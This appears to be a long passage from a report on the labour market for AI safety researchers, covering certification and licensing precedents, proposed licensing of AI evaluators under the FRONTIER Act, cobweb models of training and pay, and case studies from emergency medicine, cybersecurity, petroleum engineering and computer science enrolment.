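Some large, established organisations clearly had the capacity to grow but told MATS that internal headcount rules prevented them from hiring. From outside, such a team looks much like one without enough supervisors, since both have money and many applicants but hire few people. A research manager may help a team whose senior researchers are overloaded, but doesn't help one that has filled all its allotted posts.

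Anthropic recently reassigned technical staff to safety work, which suggests that a company can expand this work quickly when its leaders want to. The move is only weak evidence that Anthropic already had enough supervisors, because these staff need less guidance than new graduates.

MATS didn't report how many organisations had this problem, but even a few could matter, because the safety staff Glass.ai counted at four companies make up a large part of any estimate of the field. If headcount rules are what limits hiring at those companies, the shortage of supervisors explains less of the field's slow growth than the interviews suggest.

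## Certification and licensing

Employers who can't spare a senior researcher to train beginners also struggle to tell which beginners need little training. In many professions, credentials help employers identify them. Certification offers a credential to anyone who meets a standard, but people without it may still do the work. Licensing makes it illegal to do the work without the credential.

Certification tends to increase the supply of workers, while licensing tends to reduce it. The town has 40 swimming teachers, and each year 10% leave and six join, so the total eventually levels off at 60, when six also leave each year. A certificate could help good newcomers get hired and persuade them that teaching is a secure career. If it raises the number joining each year to eight, the total levels off at 80. If the council instead bans anyone from teaching without a year-long course, and the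 number joining falls to three, the total eventually shrinks to 30. Licensed teachers might stay longer because they have paid for the course and face less competition, but the share leaving each year would have to halve just for the total to level off at 60 again.

A certificate can have the same effect as a licence if nearly every employer insists on it.

### Emergency medicine

American doctors need a state licence to practise, but specialty certification is legally voluntary. Many doctors were already practising emergency medicine before it had a certificate. According to the American Board of Emergency Medicine (ABEM), which now certifies the specialty, the public began to demand better emergency care in the early 1960s, and hospitals responded with full-time emergency services. The first residency began in 1970, according to EP Monthly, a magazine for emergency physicians. The other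 medical specialties recognised ABEM in 1979, and it held its first exam in 1980.

Few doctors had completed an emergency residency by then, so ABEM also admitted people with enough experience, a route known as the practice track. *Use of Practice Tracks in the Medical Specialties* (Melanson, Sexton and Heller, 1996) reports that applicants needed 60 months and 7,000 hours of practising or teaching emergency medicine, with 2,800 of those hours in a single two-year period. Over five years, 7,000 hours comes to about 27 hours a week. Applicants had to meet these requirements by 1988, though ABEM accepted their paperwork until 1990.

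In the yearly figures from ABEM's *Application and Examination Activity* (2025), doctors count as certified once they have passed the oral exam, which comes after a written one.

| Period | Applications | Doctors certified | Certified a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 1988, practice track open | 14,901 | 7,066 | 785 |
| 1989–1999 | 9,824 | 10,592 | 963 |
| 2000–2024 | 44,426 | 41,636 | 1,665 |

In the 1990s, more doctors gained certificates than applied, because many who had applied under the practice track were still taking the exams. At the end of 2024, the board had 47,936 active certified physicians.

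ABEM doesn't divide the early applicants by route, but later figures allow a rough estimate. Applications rose 47% to 2,915 in 1988, as the deadline arrived, and had fallen to 624 by 1991, when nearly all new applicants must have come from residencies. Residencies almost certainly produced fewer graduates a year in the early 1980s, but even at 624 a year they would account for only about 5,600 of the 14,901 applications up to 1988. So at least three fifths probably came from doctors already in practice.

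These doctors already worked in emergency departments, so certifying them added no staff. The practice track did make the certified group grow faster, and it probably helped train later doctors too. Time spent teaching counted towards the 7,000 hours, so the people who ran the early residencies could earn the certificate they were preparing their students for. If ABEM had required a residency from the start, many of these teachers would have had to retrain under their own former students or stay uncertified.

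The exams also kept out many experienced doctors. The pass rate on the written exam was 67% at first and fell to 52% in 1986. In 1995, the first year with separate figures, 88% of residency-trained doctors passed on their first attempt, compared with 21% of all other candidates. The other candidates included people who had already failed, so the comparison exaggerates the advantage of a residency.

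Closing the practice track led to a lawsuit. Doctors who missed the deadline could still legally work in emergency departments, but they could get the certificate only by going back for a full residency. The board later made an exception for internists at teaching hospitals, about 100 of whom benefited, according to the American Academy of Emergency Medicine (AAEM). EP Monthly defended the closure, arguing that a specialty's standards have to rise until formal training is the only way in.

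Melanson and colleagues telephoned all 24 American specialty boards and found that 14 had once had a practice track. The 12 tracks with a fixed closing date had a median length of 7.5 years, and no board had ever reopened a track after closing it. Eight boards said they had required a residency from the beginning, so a specialty can do without a practice track, though it will start smaller.

The certificate's effect on the growth of emergency medicine is less clear. The number of residency-trained doctors taking the written exam for the first time rose from 753 in 1995 to 2,976 in 2024, or almost 5% a year. A recognised specialty is a safer career choice, which must have helped, but hospitals wanted these doctors before the board existed. ACEP Now's *The Long Road to the Recognition of Emergency Medicine*, based on an interview with the board's first executive director, attributes the specialty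 largely to changes outside academic medicine. Geriatric medicine also has a certificate but can't attract enough doctors, and hospital medicine grew quickly without its own board.

### What licences do to employment and pay

American states differ in which occupations they license, and economists have used these differences to measure the effects of licensing. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2023) compared the share of workers in each occupation and state who need a licence. Only some states license opticians, for example. If those states have fewer opticians than their size and their other occupations would suggest, the licence is a likely reason.

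The estimates imply that when an occupation goes from no licensing to complete licensing, it loses more than a quarter of its workers and hourly pay rises by about 15%. The remaining workers work slightly longer hours, but this makes up for little of the loss.

Blair and Chung (2019), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, compared places on either side of a state border where only one of the two states requires a licence. Neighbouring places tend to have similar economies, so a difference in their number of workers is less likely to have another cause. They found that licensing reduced the supply of workers by 17 to 27% on average. This comparison can overstate the national loss, because some workers may cross the border to avoid the licence. If ten people do, the gap between the two sides grows by twenty, although the country has lost no workers. Still, two different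 methods point to a reduction of roughly a fifth to a quarter, which is large for a field that is already short of people.

The usual reply is that fewer but better workers may be worth having, especially when customers can't judge quality for themselves, as with a patient choosing a surgeon. Kleiner and Soltas accounted for this by estimating how much more customers would pay for licensed work. They found that the extra value offset 80% of the higher price, so if a licence adds $10 to a bill, customers value the improvement at about $8. Workers did worse, because higher pay covered only 60% of the cost of the training the licence required. Overall, licensing reduced the benefit that workers and customers get from an occupation by about 12%.

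Most studies that look at quality directly find that licensing improves it little. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank that opposes many licences, quotes Kleiner's summary of the research, which found higher prices and "little improvement to service quality, health, and safety". One exception is midwifery. When American states and cities began to license midwives in the early twentieth century, deaths among mothers fell by roughly 7%, according to a study by Anderson, Brown and colleagues. Many midwives had no formal training at the time, so even a basic standard could save lives.

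This evidence can't settle whether doctors should need licences. The Minneapolis Fed's *The Negative Value of a Job License* points out that Kleiner and Soltas's method works only for occupations that some states license and others don't, and every state licenses medicine and law. Where mistakes are less serious or customers can easily spot bad work, the evidence favours certification over licensing, because it gives customers similar information without excluding anyone from the occupation.

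### Cybersecurity and its workforce gap

Most cybersecurity jobs require no licence, but the field has many certificates. One of the best known is the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP), which the nonprofit ISC2 awards. Candidates need five years of paid experience in at least two of the eight subjects the exam covers, though a degree or another approved credential can replace one of those years. People who pass the exam without the experience become associates and have six years to gain it.

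The CISSP therefore helps employers recognise experienced people but does little for beginners. An employer that requires it for a junior job rules out almost everyone who would want the job. In 2022 ISC2 introduced an entry-level certificate, Certified in Cybersecurity, that requires no experience.

For years ISC2 also published the best-known measure of the field's shortage, the workforce gap. Its *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024) put the world's cybersecurity workforce at 5.5 million and the gap at 4.8 million. Security Magazine reported a gap of 2.9 million in 2018.

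ISC2 surveyed people in the field about how many staff their organisations needed to be properly secure, and used a proprietary method to turn the answers into a world total. It then subtracted the number already working to get the workforce gap. If a bank has 11 security staff and its manager thinks it should have 20, the bank adds nine people to the gap, even if it has no money to hire and has advertised no jobs.

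The gap can therefore grow while hiring slows, as it did in 2024. The workforce grew by 0.1%, or about 5,500 people, while the number that respondents thought necessary rose by 8.1%, or about 760,000. Almost all of that year's 19% increase in the gap came from respondents wanting more colleagues. The share of respondents who reported cuts to their cybersecurity budget rose from 30% to 37%. The gap of 4.8 million is a shortage in the health official's sense, not a count of job openings.

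ISC2 also had a financial interest in reporting a large shortage. Fore and Suarez (2023) describe it as one of the largest certification organisations in cybersecurity. The more people believe that the field is badly short of staff, the more of them will pay for exams. ISC2 advertises its credentials too, for instance by sponsoring Help Net Security's *30 years of change. One credential still leads* (2026), an article in praise of the CISSP. This does not mean that ISC2 distorted its survey, but its respondents also had a reason to want bigger teams.

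The latest annual study, ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), does not estimate the workforce gap because, ISC2 explained, respondents now considered missing skills a bigger problem than missing people. Of the 16,029 people surveyed, 59% reported critical or significant skills needs on their teams, up from 44% a year earlier, and 34% thought their team was the right size. Asked what caused the skills shortage, 30% chose an inability to find people with the right skills, and 29% chose a lack of money to hire enough staff, which training more people would not fix.

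SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reports a similar shift. In its survey of almost 1,000 people, 60% of organisations had more trouble with staff lacking the right skills than with having too few staff, up from about 52% a year earlier. SANS sells training and ISC2 sells certificates, so both benefit from a shortage of skills at least as much as from a shortage of people.

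Job advertisements support the conclusion that employers aren't trying to hire millions of people. In its *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), the recruitment firm CyberSN counted 235,786 American postings in the first nine months of 2026, 26.4% fewer than in the same months of 2025. Zorz (2026), in *The cyber talent shortage?*, calls this a four-year low. Beginners may be the most affected. In a survey of 856 professionals by ISC2 (2026), 56% thought AI had reduced the need for entry-level roles, although 53% thought it was also creating new ones. Employers may not offer a first job even to someone whose entry-level certificate shows they are ready for it.

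### References instead of certificates in AI safety

AI safety has no certificate that employers generally accept. The employers MATS interviewed put more trust in references from researchers they knew than in credentials, interviews or even publications. They gave little weight to references from professors because, as one employer put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

Some of these organisations suggested that every fellow should leave a fellowship with a standard evaluation from their mentor, covering qualities such as research taste, speed, communication and independence. This is sensible and would take little extra effort, since the mentor has already spent three months watching the fellow work. An employer who doesn't know the mentor could at least compare the evaluation with those of other fellows.

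The difficulty is calibrating scores so that each means the same thing whoever awards it. A mentor who takes one fellow in each of MATS's three yearly cohorts needs more than three years to rate ten people. Until then, neither the mentor nor the employer can know whether "top 10%" is justified. Mentors also want their fellows to find jobs, so scores would probably gradually rise. MATS could limit this by keeping every mentor's ratings and checking them a few years later against what the fellows achieved. Mentors whose high scores had predicted little would then lose influence.

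Standard evaluations also don't help the great majority of applicants, who never get a fellowship. A work test would be fairer to them. The three-day trial that Schons and colleagues gave to consultancies was close to a practical exam and needed no references. But someone has to write and mark such a test, and a public one would have to change often to stop candidates from preparing answers in advance.

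Certificates exist for work related to AI safety research. The International Association of Privacy Professionals offers one in AI governance, and ISACA, an association of IT auditors, offers one in AI auditing to people who already have an audit or accounting credential. These certificates cover laws, standards and risk management, which are useful to companies that have to document how they use AI. They are of little use to a research team because they don't show that someone can design an experiment to find out whether a model is hiding something.

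### The debate over licensing AI evaluators

American lawmakers are considering licences for the organisations that check AI companies' safety measures, though not for individual researchers. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the main proposal, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Department of Commerce, to assess the company's protection against catastrophic risks at least every six months.

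To get a licence, an organisation would have to submit a plan describing its methods and its staff's technical qualifications, and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The bill doesn't require staff to hold a specific credential, so an organisation could hire a capable person with no degree. Smaller developers, above a lower threshold, would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety rules. Those auditors would need relevant expertise but not a licence.

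A rival draft from Anthropic would only require evaluators to register with the Department of Commerce, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Registration keeps almost nobody out, but the public learns very little from it about an evaluator's competence. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that AI companies would no longer choose who assesses them.

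The main worry about supply is that too few organisations would qualify. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentary by Amuse on X, compares this to a bridge-inspection law under which only three firms may inspect and every appointment takes nine months, so that the shortage of inspectors stops as many bridges as a ban would. The bill partly addresses this. Companies wouldn't have to hire a verifier until a year after the first licence went to an organisation that could take on a client, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on capacity and barriers to entry. But the one-year period would begin for every company as soon as one such organisation was licensed.

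For the first year or two, a licensing law would mostly move experienced people from research to assessment. If it covered five companies and each assessment occupied 20 technical people (both numbers are invented), verifiers would need 100 people, or 11% of a pool of 900. Some of the best candidates work at the companies under assessment and would have to leave, and perhaps sell their shares, to be independent. Compulsory audits would also create steady jobs outside the AI companies, which might later draw new people into the field.

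Supporters think private verifiers are the best way to deal with immature methods. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea, praises the bill for licensing competing organisations without fixing one testing method in law. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that the government shouldn't run the tests itself because they don't exist yet. The immaturity of the methods is also a reason to doubt licensing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are supposed to. A government licence could therefore give the public more confidence in an assessment than it deserves.

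Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and on 1 December Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was unclear what Congress would do about AI.

### What an exam could cover

An exam is useful only if it tests knowledge that will still matter when candidates start work. In 2024, an interpretability exam would surely have included sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into separate features. By March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given them a lower priority, partly because a simpler method was better at detecting harmful requests. If a committee had taken two years to write that exam, it would have tested candidates on methods that were already out of favor.

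Employers' needs also change. Most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed wanted people who could run experiments quickly within an existing line of research. But a majority expected people who could create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine work. A certificate in running standard experiments might therefore lose much of its value soon after the first people earned it.

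Other parts of the work change slowly. A safety researcher needs statistics, programming and the habit of looking for mundane explanations of exciting results, just as one did five years ago. But employers can already test programming, and many applicants have degrees that cover statistics. Employers find research taste hardest to judge, and a written exam is unlikely to measure it.

Emergency medicine had a similar problem, since a doctor can know the textbook and still make poor decisions under pressure. ABEM added the oral exam to address this. AI safety could try something comparable by giving candidates a week to find a flaw planted in a model. Examiners could plant a new flaw every year and let candidates use any method, so the exam wouldn't depend on one technique. It would take experienced researchers' time, but much less than a three-month placement.

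Credentials in such a field should also expire. The FRONTIER Act would let the government revoke a verifier's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete, and a certificate for individuals could lapse after two or three years. But people who have to keep requalifying may decide that the credential isn't worth the trouble, particularly if employers still prefer to call someone they know.

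## Employer demand, pay and cycles of shortage and glut

A certificate or fellowship adds someone to a field only if an employer has a job for them. In a textbook market, pay adjusts until the number of jobs matches the number of workers. Employers who can't fill jobs offer higher pay, which attracts people who train or move from other work and leads employers to cut their least valuable jobs. But for much of the 1950s, American employers complained that they couldn't find enough engineers and scientists, even though they were free to pay more.

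### How vacancies can last

Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, argued that a shortage can persist if demand keeps growing while pay is slow to adjust. Employers need time to realise that their offers are too low, and long-term contracts delay raises further. By the time pay is high enough to fill last year's posts, employers have created new ones. According to Köllő, Nagy and Tóth, in *How to Define Labour Shortage*, Arrow and Capron blamed the shortage of the 1950s mainly on extremely rapid growth in demand, and partly on the slow adjustment of pay.

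Here is a small example with invented numbers. Employers in a field want 60 more people every year. Each $1,000 added to yearly pay removes ten vacancies, because employers drop four posts and six more people apply. Pay therefore has to rise by $6,000 a year just to stop vacancies from increasing. If each vacancy leads employers to raise pay by $50 a year, they will reach $6,000 only when there are 120 vacancies. The number climbs towards 120 and stays there for as long as demand keeps growing. In general, it settles at

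vacancies = e / (m × k)

where e is the number of posts added each year, m is the number of vacancies that each extra dollar of pay removes (0.01 here), and k is the yearly pay rise per vacancy ($50).

If employers react twice as fast, only 60 posts stay empty. Pay still ends up rising by $6,000 a year, so you can't tell from its growth rate how many vacancies there are.

### Testing for a shortage

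Blank and Stigler (1957), in *Demand and Supply*, proposed testing for a shortage of engineers by checking whether their pay had risen relative to pay in other occupations, as it should when demand grows faster than supply. They did not define a shortage as a shortfall from the number of engineers a planner thinks the country ought to have, because nobody agreed on that number.

Applying the test to engineers, Blank and Stigler concluded that there had been no substantial shortage up to at least 1955. From 1929 to the early 1950s, engineers' pay fell by about a third relative to the average for all employees. It recovered slightly after the Korean War began in 1950, but so did pay for other graduates. Between 1950 and 1956, starting pay rose by 51.5% for engineering graduates and by 49.4% for graduates in all fields.

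This is strong evidence against a shortage lasting decades, since lasting vacancies should also push up pay in Arrow and Capron's model. It is weaker evidence about the early 1950s, because the test can miss a shortage that has just begun, especially if employers react slowly. In the example above, 47 posts are empty after one year, but pay has risen by only about $1,300.

It is still more reliable than asking employers. Köllő and colleagues report that more than 80% of Hungarian industrial companies complained of a labour shortage, while barely 2% of posts were vacant. They also cite a study of Russia in which the companies that complained were less efficient and paid less than average. Employers who report a shortage may mean that they can't find workers at the pay they offer.

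Kuehn and Salzman (2018) found in *The Engineering Labor Market* that petroleum engineering was the only American engineering field in which pay rose sharply between 2005 and 2014. They also found that pay for civil, industrial and mechanical engineers did not grow from 2011 to 2014, although a presidential council of business leaders had called in 2011 for 10,000 more engineering graduates a year.

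### The cobweb model

Rising pay attracts students, but they graduate years later. The cobweb model describes what happens if students choose a subject by looking only at what it pays today. It has two equations:

w(t) = a − b × Q(t)

Q(t) = c + d × w(t − L)

Here w(t) is starting pay in year t, Q(t) is the number of graduates that year, and L is the length of training. The first equation describes employers, who pay less when there are more graduates. The second describes students, who enrol in larger numbers when pay is high.

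The two equations balance when pay is (a − bc)/(1 + bd). If pay is above or below that level, the gap changes sign every L years and its size is multiplied by bd. The swings shrink and the market settles if bd is below 1, continue at the same size if bd is exactly 1, and grow if bd is above 1.

For example, suppose a four-year degree produces 1,000 graduates a year, who start on $80,000, and each extra graduate lowers starting pay by $50. Demand then jumps, so employers would pay the same 1,000 people $96,000 each. In the first case below, each extra $1,000 of starting pay attracts 12 more students, so bd is 0.6. In the second case, it attracts 24 more, so bd is 1.2.

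| Years after the jump | Graduates a year, bd = 0.6 | Starting pay | Graduates a year, bd = 1.2 | Starting pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 1,000 | $96,000 | 1,000 | $96,000 |
| 4–7 | 1,192 | $86,400 | 1,384 | $76,800 |
| 8–11 | 1,077 | $92,200 | 923 | $99,800 |
| 12–15 | 1,146 | $88,700 | 1,476 | $72,200 |
| Balance | 1,120 | $90,000 | 1,175 | $87,300 |

In the first case pay is close to its new level after 12 years. In the second it never gets there, and the students who enrol when pay is $96,000 graduate into a market that pays less than it did before the jump. Swings in real labour markets can't grow forever, because eventually hardly anyone enrols or employers find another way to do the work.

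Any way of adding workers without a long training course also shortens the cycle. The National Academy of Engineering's *Cobweb Model of the Engineering Labor Market* (2018) gives the example of skilled immigration, which can add engineers within about a year.

Freeman's *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976) applied the model to the American engineering market of 1948 to 1972 and became the standard reference for cobweb cycles among engineers. *Engineering undergraduate enrollment and the engineering labor market* (1988), a Virginia Tech thesis, repeated his analysis and extended it to 1986. The extended model closely matched first-year enrolment. Engineers' starting pay relative to other graduates' and spending on research and development helped explain enrolment, but demographic trends did not.

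### Students who look ahead

The cobweb model assumes that students never learn. A student who notices that engineering classes are unusually full could predict a crowded job market in four years and choose another subject. In the example with bd at 0.6, students who knew both equations would expect a starting salary of $90,000. Of these students, 1,120 would enrol, and the market would reach its new balance in year four without any swings.

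Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, tested a model of this kind. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* describes an earlier version with four equations. In the first, engineers' pay depends on the number of engineers and employers' demand for them. In the second, the number of new students depends on the pay they expect over a career, the appeal of other professions and the previous year's intake. The third calculates the number of engineers by taking last year's total, subtracting leavers and adding entrants. The fourth calculates career prospects from expected future pay, giving less weight to more distant earnings.

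Ryoo and Rosen tried several assumptions about what students expect, including the cobweb assumption that current pay will continue. They found that students responded strongly to career prospects and seemed to look ahead to some extent. Large classes already in engineering schools discouraged new students from enrolling. Enrolment should therefore swing less than the cobweb model predicts.

The disagreement matters for anyone who pays for training. If students look only at current pay, a government can improve on their choices by counting how many are enrolled. It could warn them when classes are too large, or fund more places during a slump so that enough people graduate in the next boom. If students take class sizes into account, they would learn nothing new from the warning. A subsidy would also deter some people, because they would expect more competition when they graduate. Ryoo and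 Rosen concluded that subsidising technical training ahead of demand is a mistake unless the government can predict the market better than the people in it.

That conclusion is about predicting what employers will want. Donors usually fund AI safety for a different reason: they think employers want less of this research than society needs. Holding that view doesn't require them to be any better at forecasting, but it does mean they have to pay for jobs as well as training, or the new researchers will graduate to find too few jobs.

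Doctoral students may look ahead less than engineers do. Blume-Kohout and Clack (2013), in *Are Graduate Students Rational?*, studied American biomedical doctorates around the time the government doubled its budget for medical research. A 1% rise in biomedical scientists' current relative pay was associated with about 3.4% more new students. Each additional government-funded place brought in about one more student. Many of these students graduated after the budget had stopped growing, and from 2006 the number of new PhDs generally exceeded the growth in related jobs.

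The pay estimate is uncertain because it rests on about a dozen yearly observations. The link with funded places is more plausible, because a new student can be sure of a stipend now but can only guess at the job market in six years. The National Academies workshop that discussed Ryoo and Rosen's model raised the same worry about longer degrees. It added that turning points in demand appear in the data only years later, and that students may overestimate their own chances.

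Even students who predict demand perfectly may not respond much to a jump in it if training is long. QuantEcon, a collection of online economics lectures, simulates Ryoo and Rosen's model with courses of 4, 7 and 10 years. A jump in demand that fades by 20% a year attracts fewer students the longer the course is, because 41% of the jump is left after four years but only 11% after ten. People who expect AI safety jobs to be plentiful for only a few years would be right not to start a doctorate to get one.

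The market adjusts slowly even when students are forward-looking. Majumdar and Shimmotsu (2006), in *Enrollment Responses to Labour Market Conditions*, fitted a similar model to Canadian engineers and scientists. After a permanent increase in research spending, the market took about 6 to 12 years to come within 80% of its new level, including four years of training. A one-off increase first raised the number of science graduates, then left it below normal for a long time while employers absorbed the extra people. Donors who give generously for a few years and then stop could have the same effect.

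### Petroleum engineers

The number of American petroleum engineering graduates has grown faster than in any other engineering field. *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets* (Lynn, Salzman and Kuehn, 2018) covers the field from the late 1990s to 2015. Oil companies had hired heavily in the 1970s and early 1980s but very little afterwards. By about 2002 the engineers from that boom were retiring, and job openings began to outnumber graduates. The oil price then soared in 2008, which made difficult oil fields worth exploring.

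Average starting pay, in 2014 dollars, was about $73,000 in 2003 and still under $74,000 in 2008. It jumped to $91,000 in 2009 and peaked at $99,000 in 2013. Universities awarded 252 bachelor's degrees in the subject in 2003, 521 in 2008, 1,030 in 2011 and at least 1,383 in 2015.

Lynn and colleagues call this a textbook case of a working market, in which higher pay leads to more graduates. The dates don't quite fit, because most people who graduated in 2011 had started their degrees in about 2007, two years before pay jumped. Some may have switched from other subjects after the jump, and others may have heard about the coming retirements and planned ahead, as Ryoo and Rosen's students do.

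The next group of students seems to fit the cobweb model much better. Between autumn 2011 and autumn 2012, the number of first-year students rose by 55%, from 1,388 to 2,153. On a four-year course, the larger class would graduate in 2016. But the oil price collapsed in 2014 and early 2015, and only two thirds of the 2015 graduates found jobs in oil and gas, compared with 95% a year earlier. Mississippi State University, which had closed its programme in 1995, reopened it in 2014. It expected 25 students in autumn 2015 and got 67, just as companies were laying people off.

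Two of the largest departments, both in Texas, had limited their growth, but others had not. In March 2015, Lynn and colleagues asked 13 department heads about their capacity. Only four replied, and three of them worried that universities had expanded too much.

Government forecasters predicted demand no better than the students did. The Bureau of Labor Statistics predicted falling employment in every edition of its careers handbook from 2002 to 2008, while companies were struggling to replace retiring staff. It later forecast growth of 26% between 2012 and 2022, then cut its next ten-year forecast to 10% after the oil price fell. This supports Ryoo and Rosen's doubts about training people ahead of demand.

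Petroleum engineering graduates can't account for all of the growth in the workforce. One survey shows that the number of petroleum engineers rose from about 23,600 in 2003 to 37,300 in 2013. Ten graduating classes the size of 2011's would have supplied only 10,300 people, and most classes were smaller. Many of the rest probably came from mechanical and chemical engineering, whose graduates can also do the job. Average pay rose by just under 25% over the same ten years.

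Lynn and colleagues calculate from these figures that each 1% rise in pay went with 2.4% more petroleum engineers. A second survey gives 5.7%, mainly because it found far fewer engineers in 2003. Lynn and colleagues warn that such numbers apply to long periods and small occupations. A field with 20,000 people can double by attracting a small share of the country's engineers, and so can AI safety. But oil companies already have experienced staff who can help train a chemical engineer for oil work, while AI safety is short of experienced people.

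### Hospital medicine

Hospital medicine grew even faster, without waiting for students to train. Its doctors, called hospitalists, look after patients only while they are in hospital. Before the field got its name in 1996, patients' own doctors usually did this work, visiting the wards before or after office hours. Within about 20 years, tens of thousands of American doctors were working as hospitalists.

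Hospitals created these posts because a doctor who is in the building all day can respond quickly to test results and send patients home sooner. Hospitals could fill the posts because the country already had plenty of suitable doctors. Internists spend much of their residency treating hospital patients, so they could become hospitalists without another degree or residency. In the cobweb model, L was close to zero, and a higher salary could bring in more doctors within months.

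Many hospitalists would otherwise have treated patients in offices and clinics, so hospital medicine did not give the country more doctors. Its growth still suggests what a donor can achieve by paying for posts in AI safety. New junior posts could probably attract many of the people on MATS's waiting list within weeks, but new senior posts would mostly move researchers from one safety organisation to another.

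### The fall in computing students

Fewer American students are now enrolling in computer and information science, which supplies many of AI safety's recruits. In autumn 2025 enrolment in the subject fell at every level, by as much as 14.0% among graduate students, according to *Fall Undergraduate Enrollment Shows Overall Growth Despite Decline at Private Colleges* (2026) from the National Student Clearinghouse, a nonprofit that collects enrolment data from colleges. A year later, undergraduate enrolment on four-year courses in the subject fell by another 12.4%, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Undergraduate enrollment inched up this fall, while master’s dips 3.7%* (2026).

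*Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Rembert, 2026) reports that enrolment fell over two years by 18.4% for undergraduates and 27.1% for graduate students. The graduate figure looks slightly too high, because a fall of 14.0% followed by one of a little over 10% comes to about 23%. The 2026 data are preliminary and cover fewer than half of the institutions that normally report, so the final figures in January may differ.

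Students have good reasons to hesitate. In 2024, 7.0% of recent computer science graduates were unemployed, about three percentage points above the overall unemployment rate. In KIOS's *More students are going to college. Affordability and workforce training are factors* (2026), the Clearinghouse's research director said that students see the layoffs at technology companies and the rise of AI, and that fewer foreign students are coming.

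The entering classes have probably shrunk by more than total enrolment, because the total includes people who chose the subject years ago. If the four undergraduate years used to be the same size and the whole 18.4% loss fell on the two newest, those two classes would be about 37% smaller. That is an upper estimate, since some older students must have changed subject. *Computer science degrees may be losing their charm* (Monsanto, 2026) reports a similar fall at one large department, Georgia Tech's, which had 35% fewer new computer science students in 2025 than in 2022. On a four-year course, the smaller classes will graduate from 2029.

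The cobweb model would then predict a shortage of programmers and rising pay around 2030. But the model assumes constant demand, and AI may be permanently reducing the need for junior programmers. In that case students are right to leave, and the smaller classes will match a smaller number of jobs. *Training for Obsolescence?* (Peterson, 2025) describes how colleges may expand courses in skills that employers are about to stop paying for, because AI makes some skills easier to teach and also lowers their value at work. Unlike in the cobweb model, pay for these skills doesn't recover when fewer people learn them.

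The decline matters less for AI safety than its size suggests. At its recent growth rate, the field needs only a few hundred entrants a year, and it already turns away most junior applicants. Recruiting may even become easier over the next few years, because graduates who can't get programming jobs will look elsewhere. Many good mathematics students may also have chosen engineering, where undergraduate enrolment rose by more than 6% in autumn 2026, and some could move into AI later. The larger risk is a shortage of senior researchers in the late 2030s, if the students who stay away now include people who would have become very good at this work.

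### Demand created by law

Most employers hire when they expect to benefit, but a law can create demand on a fixed date. In Illinois, large AI developers will need an independent audit every year from 2028. Auditors know roughly when the work will arrive and can expect it to continue as long as the law does. This gives them time to retrain people from computer security or AI companies, or to hire people who finish fellowships in 2027. Anyone who starts a doctorate now will finish too late for the first audits.

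Compulsory audits also make pay more sensitive to a shortage. A company can drop a research post that becomes too expensive, but it can't skip an audit that the law requires, so companies will bid against one another when there are too few auditors. This makes b larger in the cobweb equations, so a small shortage raises pay a lot and a small surplus lowers it a lot. If high pay then leads many people to train as auditors, bd could exceed 1.

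The audits may need few people at first. If the law covers six companies and each audit takes ten people three months (again, invented numbers), the audits need 15 FTEs over the year. If all six fall due in the same quarter, they need 60 people at once, most of whom will have to find other work for the rest of the year. Spreading the deadlines over the year would cut that to 15 people. Some of the staff could be lawyers or ordinary auditors, depending on how much of the work is checking documents and how much is testing models.

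A legal requirement can disappear more suddenly than market demand, for example if Congress overrides state AI laws. Organisations that expect this will be reluctant to train permanent staff and may borrow researchers instead.

### Competing with AI development

Many people who can do technical safety research could also help build more capable models. *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands* (Arrow, 1958) shows that when several groups of employers draw on the same people, continued growth in demand from one group usually ends up raising pay in all of them, even where demand isn't growing. AI developers' demand can therefore raise the cost of hiring safety researchers even if demand for safety research doesn't grow.

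This makes Blank and Stigler's test harder to apply. If safety researchers' pay rises faster than the national average, the cause may simply be that AI companies are hiring more engineers. Comparing their pay with that of similarly skilled people in AI development would be more useful, but no public record of safety salaries seems to exist.

Blank and Stigler also assumed that no single employer could hold pay down, since the largest private employer employed only about 2% of American engineers. Employment in AI safety is far more concentrated. The 119 people Glass.ai found at Anthropic would be about 13% of a pool of 890. Many researchers also accept lower pay for work they consider important, which lets some employers pay below the going rate for years. Flat pay in AI safety would therefore be weaker evidence against a shortage than it was for engineers in the 1950s.

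Nonprofits, universities and government bodies probably find it hardest to compete, because AI companies can offer their safety staff much the same pay as their other engineers. The gap already exists among beginners, as Anthropic pays its fellows a higher stipend than MATS does.

A nonprofit that employs 15 researchers at $200,000 each spends $3 million a year on their salaries. If AI companies push the going rate to $300,000, the same budget pays for only ten people. A donor who then increases the budget by half buys no extra research, though without the money the nonprofit might have lost five researchers. Even if the existing staff would stay at $200,000, the nonprofit might have to offer $300,000 to hire a sixteenth. If it has to pay everyone equally, it must also give the other 15 a rise of $100,000 each. The new researcher then adds $1.8 million a year to the salary bill, and the nonprofit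 may well leave the post empty.

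## Whether money alone closes a gap

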